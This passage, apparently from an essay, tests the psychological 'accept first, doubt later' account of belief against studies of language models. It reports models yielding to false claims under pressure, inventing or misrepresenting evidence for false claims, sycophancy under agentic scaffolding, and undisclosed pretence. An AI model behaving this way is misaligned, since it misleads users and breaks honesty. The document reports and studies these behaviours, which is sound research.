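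If seeing a claim early were enough to make a model accept it, both kinds of note should have done more harm early. The bare note's effect fits the copying described earlier, because the note names an answer just before the model has to give one. The argument may work differently, because it can influence the hidden states of the question and all the options only if it comes before them. Ni tested only one model and did not examine its internals, so this explanation is a guess.

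In another experiment, Ni showed the model a correct worked answer before the wrong note, using 100 questions that it sometimes got wrong. Of the answers that had been right at first, the model gave up 27.6% after a bare wrong note, but only 1.9% if its own earlier reasoning was in the context. The reasoning protected right answers about as well when Ni attributed it to another participant. It also made wrong answers harder to correct, as a bare correct note fixed 80.2% of wrong first answers without the earlier reasoning and 23.3% with it. So in this test, an answer already in the context was hard to change whether it was right or wrong. The acceptance-first account instead predicts that rejecting falsehoods is especially hard.

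### Taking a claim back

A user may also withdraw a claim without saying it is false. Since the claim's hidden states remain, we might expect a model to keep relying on it. Park and colleagues tested this in ten open models. In their simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. The user first said that candidate B had priority, then withdrew that statement and asked again.

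The models chose correctly 93.1% of the time when the scores now favoured somebody else, but only 46.7% of the time when B also had the highest score and should have stayed the winner. They seldom kept using the withdrawn claim, and much more often dropped a conclusion that still had good support. In some of their written explanations, they left B out of the comparison. Asking for brief reasoning raised accuracy in the cases where B should have stayed the winner from 46.7% to 74.5%.

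Two tests of logical inference showed the same pattern, but in a test of tracking events in a story, the models did slightly worse when the answer had to change (56.4%) than when it had to stay the same (64.5%). Part of the effect may come from asking the model twice, which can suggest that its earlier answer was wrong. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model cannot abandon what it read first.

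Researchers can also remove the claim from a model's input, which they cannot do with a person. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) chose questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then contradicted it up to four times, with increasing insistence, until it adopted a particular false answer. When they asked the question again, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the whole conversation still in the context, and in 42 with a neutral exchange in its place.

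Other models recovered without any deletion. Qwen 3.5 4B gave the correct answer to 93% of the questions on which it had just adopted a false one, even though the conversation was still in its context. It had accepted the false answers in the sense of stating them, but one turn later it mostly didn't rely on them. A wrong reply after pressure also doesn't necessarily mean the model still endorses the falsehood. In one set of 126 replies from five models, 68 were correct, 36 hedged or declined to answer, and 20 endorsed the falsehood.

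### Doubt before agreement in written reasoning

Written reasoning unfolds one step at a time, so it is the closest match to the sequence psychologists describe. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (May 2026), Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi turned each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. The table gives the share of claims that the models handled correctly, averaged over the five requests. A reply to a false claim counted as correct if it disagreed with the claim.

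| Model | True, little or no reasoning | True, reasoning | False, little or no reasoning | False, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.2% | 75.1% | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.8% | 69.8% | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 77.3% | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3% | 74.1% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 73.7% |

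Turning off a model's reasoning is a little like interrupting a person. If models accept claims first and reject false ones afterwards, turning it off should make them worse at handling false claims but not true ones. As predicted, reasoning helped four of the six models with false claims but not with true ones. But gpt-oss-20b improved about equally on both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved almost entirely on true claims.

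The results for the four models that fit the theory are open to the same objection as Gilbert's. A model that became readier to disagree with everything would also do better on false claims and worse on true ones. Qwen3 8B gained 12.5 points on false claims and lost 7.0 on true ones, so at least some of its gain may come from disagreeing more readily. The study wasn't a test of the theory and didn't correct for this.

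Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, and 37 to 70% when the user demanded an article with evidence. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed some uncertainty. In most of those, the model then made a small factual error while gathering support, and later steps built on that error. In 43% of the cases the model selected or misrepresented the facts, and in about 12% it invented evidence. Because the sample included only failures, it can't show how often uncertainty leads to a correction.

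Problems with a missing premise show more clearly that models doubt early. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from each of 582 school arithmetic problems. In one, the model has to work out how far James runs in a week from the number of sprints he runs, without knowing how long a sprint is. They split the written reasoning of four models into steps and had GPT-4o check each step for doubts about whether the problem had a solution. The models expressed such doubts in 83 to 100% of their replies, on average between the second and fourth step.

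When a problem was missing a number, DeepSeek-R1 suspected something was wrong 95.5% of the time but declined to answer, or asked for the number, only 16.5% of the time. It also wrote 3,246 tokens on average, compared with 1,226 for the intact problems. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, declined 46.9% of the time in about 200 tokens. Fan and colleagues suggest that training rewarded models for reaching correct answers without doing enough to limit the length of their reasoning. These models are now old, and the pattern isn't uniform, since OpenAI's o1 also reasoned at length but declined 55.7% of the time.

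The number was missing rather than false, so the models had nothing to accept at the start. They identified the need for an assumption before they supplied one, which is again the opposite of accepting first and doubting later.

Agreement with a user can also develop while a model reasons. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examined models' intermediate layers and concluded that the tendency to side with the user changes during reasoning and isn't fixed when the model reads the input. This fits Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical experiment, in which a small reasoning model typically moved towards the false answer only partway through its reasoning.

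Models sometimes give a wrong answer and then retract it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) had models state wrong answers and continue writing, and found that they were more likely to retract an answer if their hidden states marked it as false. Changing those hidden states also changed how often the models retracted. If the hidden states already marked an answer as false when the model gave it, the model never accepted the answer in the representing sense, so the later retraction isn't a change of internal belief.

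### Truth bias

Psychologists use the term truth bias for people's tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. In 2024, Markowitz and Hancock reported that language models had a stronger truth bias than people. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), early models judged between 67 and 99% of statements honest. If half the statements in a test are lies, a model that judges 99% of all the statements honest can detect at most 2% of the lies.

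The same paper reports that Barkett and colleagues found a lower average rate, 59.3%, for reasoning models in 2025. These models are evidently less credulous on this measure, and the highest early rates are a poor guide to current rates.

A strong truth bias fits either account. A model could represent a statement neutrally, find nothing against it and then answer "honest", as truth-default theory says people do. Or it could habitually answer "honest" when it can't tell. These tests record the final verdict and provide little evidence about what came before it, as with the experiments in which people guessed "true" more often than "false".

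### Supposing something without believing it

Someone who says "Suppose the meeting were on the 12th" wants the listener to reason from that date without believing it. The understanding-first account easily allows this, but the strong version of the acceptance-first account that Mandelbaum defends does not, because it holds that nobody can consider a claim without believing it. Supposing could also explain many cases in which a model seems to have accepted something false.

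Some models state that they are accepting a premise only for the sake of argument. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk 16 models out of five well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round and that two plus two is four. They appealed to trust between the user and the model, and argued that a system trained on text can't know anything for certain. A supplement to an earlier version of the paper shows GPT-5.2 agreeing to treat a flat Earth "as a stipulated premise" for the conversation while declining to affirm it as a fact.

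Sokol and colleagues counted a reply as giving in only if it asserted the falsehood or explicitly withheld judgment about the fact, so openly hypothetical replies like this did not count. By that standard, every model eventually gave in on at least some runs, though the newer ones took longer. The earlier supplement had reported no such reply from GPT-5.2 in 65 turns with its normal settings. When the researchers gave it a "friendly" personality, it eventually put the chance that the Moon landings happened at 50%, which is suspended judgment rather than a false belief.

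A model can also accept a claim for the sake of argument without saying so. Gemini 3 Pro stated that evolution is false, then refused to repeat this in its next reply and said it had been trying to work within the user's framework. If so, the earlier statement was a kind of pretence, but a model's account of its own earlier output may be wrong. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out pretence that a model doesn't disclose. They also didn't test the same arguments on people, so the results don't show that people would resist them for longer than models do.

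In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for evidence in models' hidden states. They asked models for facts that take two steps to work out, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. The model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid, and nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. Three scripted participants then said the answer was Rome. When the model gave in and answered "Rome", Ni and Zou translated a middle layer's hidden state into the words the model was poised to produce, and checked whether "Spain" was still among the top 100.

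In such cases, the method found the original linking entity, such as a country, more often than an unrelated one in all four models. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for a small Gemma 4 model, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the model's own earlier answer was hidden, the differences were 25 to 43 points, so the models could work out the link from the question alone. When models gave in, their hidden states also represented the entity behind the false answer, such as Italy, more strongly than when a participant had merely mentioned that answer.

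So the two incompatible premises can be present together, in the same layers and at the same token. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the model believes one claim and then replaces it with another, or one in which the false answer erases what the model knew. But this evidence doesn't justify calling either premise a belief, and Ni and Zou don't do so. A question about the Sagrada Família may activate a representation of Spain whatever the model goes on to answer. Artificially strengthening the original link restored the original answer only in the two Qwen models, so the other models may not have been using that link.

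Models can distinguish saying from believing in somebody else's speech. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which sound absurd as sincere statements. When the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment, the models were more likely to say the sentence made sense, by 40 points without reasoning and 53 with it. Their written reasoning suggested that they were applying a rule they had learned about this well-known puzzle. The result doesn't show that they separate supposing from believing in their own processing.

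It would help users if models always said when they were supposing something. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes training a model to do this on 120,000 problems with missing premises. The training rewarded the model for asking about the gap, giving a conditional answer or declining to answer. The model got better at handling such problems, and its ordinary reasoning remained competitive.

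### Clutter and cognitive load

In Gilbert's experiments, a second task was supposed to use up the effort that people need to reject a claim. A cluttered context affects a model differently. A standard model passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the context has 100 tokens or 100,000, so irrelevant text doesn't take processing steps away from a doubtful claim. The amount of calculation even goes up, because attention has more tokens to compare. But clutter can draw attention weight away from the relevant sentence and make it harder to find.

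Clutter doesn't consistently make models accept more false claims, which it should do if it worked like cognitive load. In Ni's experiment, adding a paragraph of unrelated everyday sentences to the false note lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points, wherever the note was placed. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu found that irrelevant passages raised acceptance of false claims, while Eliav's models mostly declined to answer when given very long texts. Limiting written reasoning is a better analogy for an interruption, because it removes steps in which the model could have rejected the claim.

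Nobody appears to have run Gilbert's design on a language model. Copying it directly would achieve little, because a model that reads "A twyrin is a doctor" followed by "false" still has both in its context during the test, and an interrupting tone would not stop it from attending to them. Researchers could instead block attention from all later tokens to the verdict, for both true and false statements, and then test the model on those statements. If, after correction for guessing, it answered "true" more often and "no information" less often than it did for statements it had never read, that would suggest acceptance by default.

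Researchers could also examine the model's hidden states at the end of the claim, before any verdict arrives. Training gives the model no information about twyrins, so it has no basis for marking the claim as true or false. The acceptance-first account predicts that the hidden states would resemble those for familiar truths. The understanding-first account predicts that they would resemble those for neither truths nor falsehoods, the kind of signal that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report. Researchers would then have to change that signal and see whether the model's inferences about twyrins changed too.
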